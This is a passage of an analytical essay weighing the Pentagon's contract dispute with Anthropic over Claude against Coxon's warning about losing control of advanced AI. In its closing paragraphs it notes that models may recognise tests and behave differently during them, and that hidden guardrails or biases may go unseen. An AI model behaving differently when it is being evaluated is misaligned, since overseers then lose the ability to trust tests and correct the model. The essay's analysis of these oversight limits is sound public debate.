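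Anthropic also had interests in the dispute. Amodei told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes", and the D.C. Circuit noted evidence that the refusal had helped the company's business. Anthropic's own executives gave the account of how little control it has over installed models. The government could have challenged that account with its own experts but didn't, so the account deserves more trust than an untested company statement. Michael's claim about shutting Claude off in mid-operation deserves less trust, because he stopped making it once Anthropic had answered in court.

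Such interests are a good reason to check people's claims, especially when nobody else can see the evidence, but they don't show that the claims are false. Michael's record in the Anthropic case therefore can't settle whether Coxon's warning was right.

The contract dispute was also about how people use AI, whereas Coxon's warning was about losing control of it. Someone who agrees with Michael that generals shouldn't need a company's permission, or who supports both of Anthropic's limits, could either accept or dismiss the idea that superintelligence might kill everyone.

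Coxon and the Pentagon both object to a few people in San Francisco deciding for everyone else, though they disagree about what the AI companies are getting wrong. Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" must not determine the fate of the armed forces, and Coxon wrote that nobody should launch a gamble with humanity's future from a private company's Slack.

The Pentagon's legal argument is closest to Coxon's warning in its concern about what nobody can see inside a model. Michael wrote in his memo that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and could contain hidden biases. According to Lawfare, the government feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests every model before using it. That answer is weaker if models can recognize tests and behave differently during them, as Coxon said and later evidence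 supports.

Michael worried that a company might hide something in a model, while Coxon worried that training might produce dangerous behavior no one intended. Both worries arise because people can't inspect a model well enough to be sure what it will do. The government conceded that this is true of every such model, not only Anthropic's. Replacing Claude with a rival's model may give the Pentagon a supplier it trusts more, but the Pentagon still won't be able to inspect the new model well enough to be sure what it will do.
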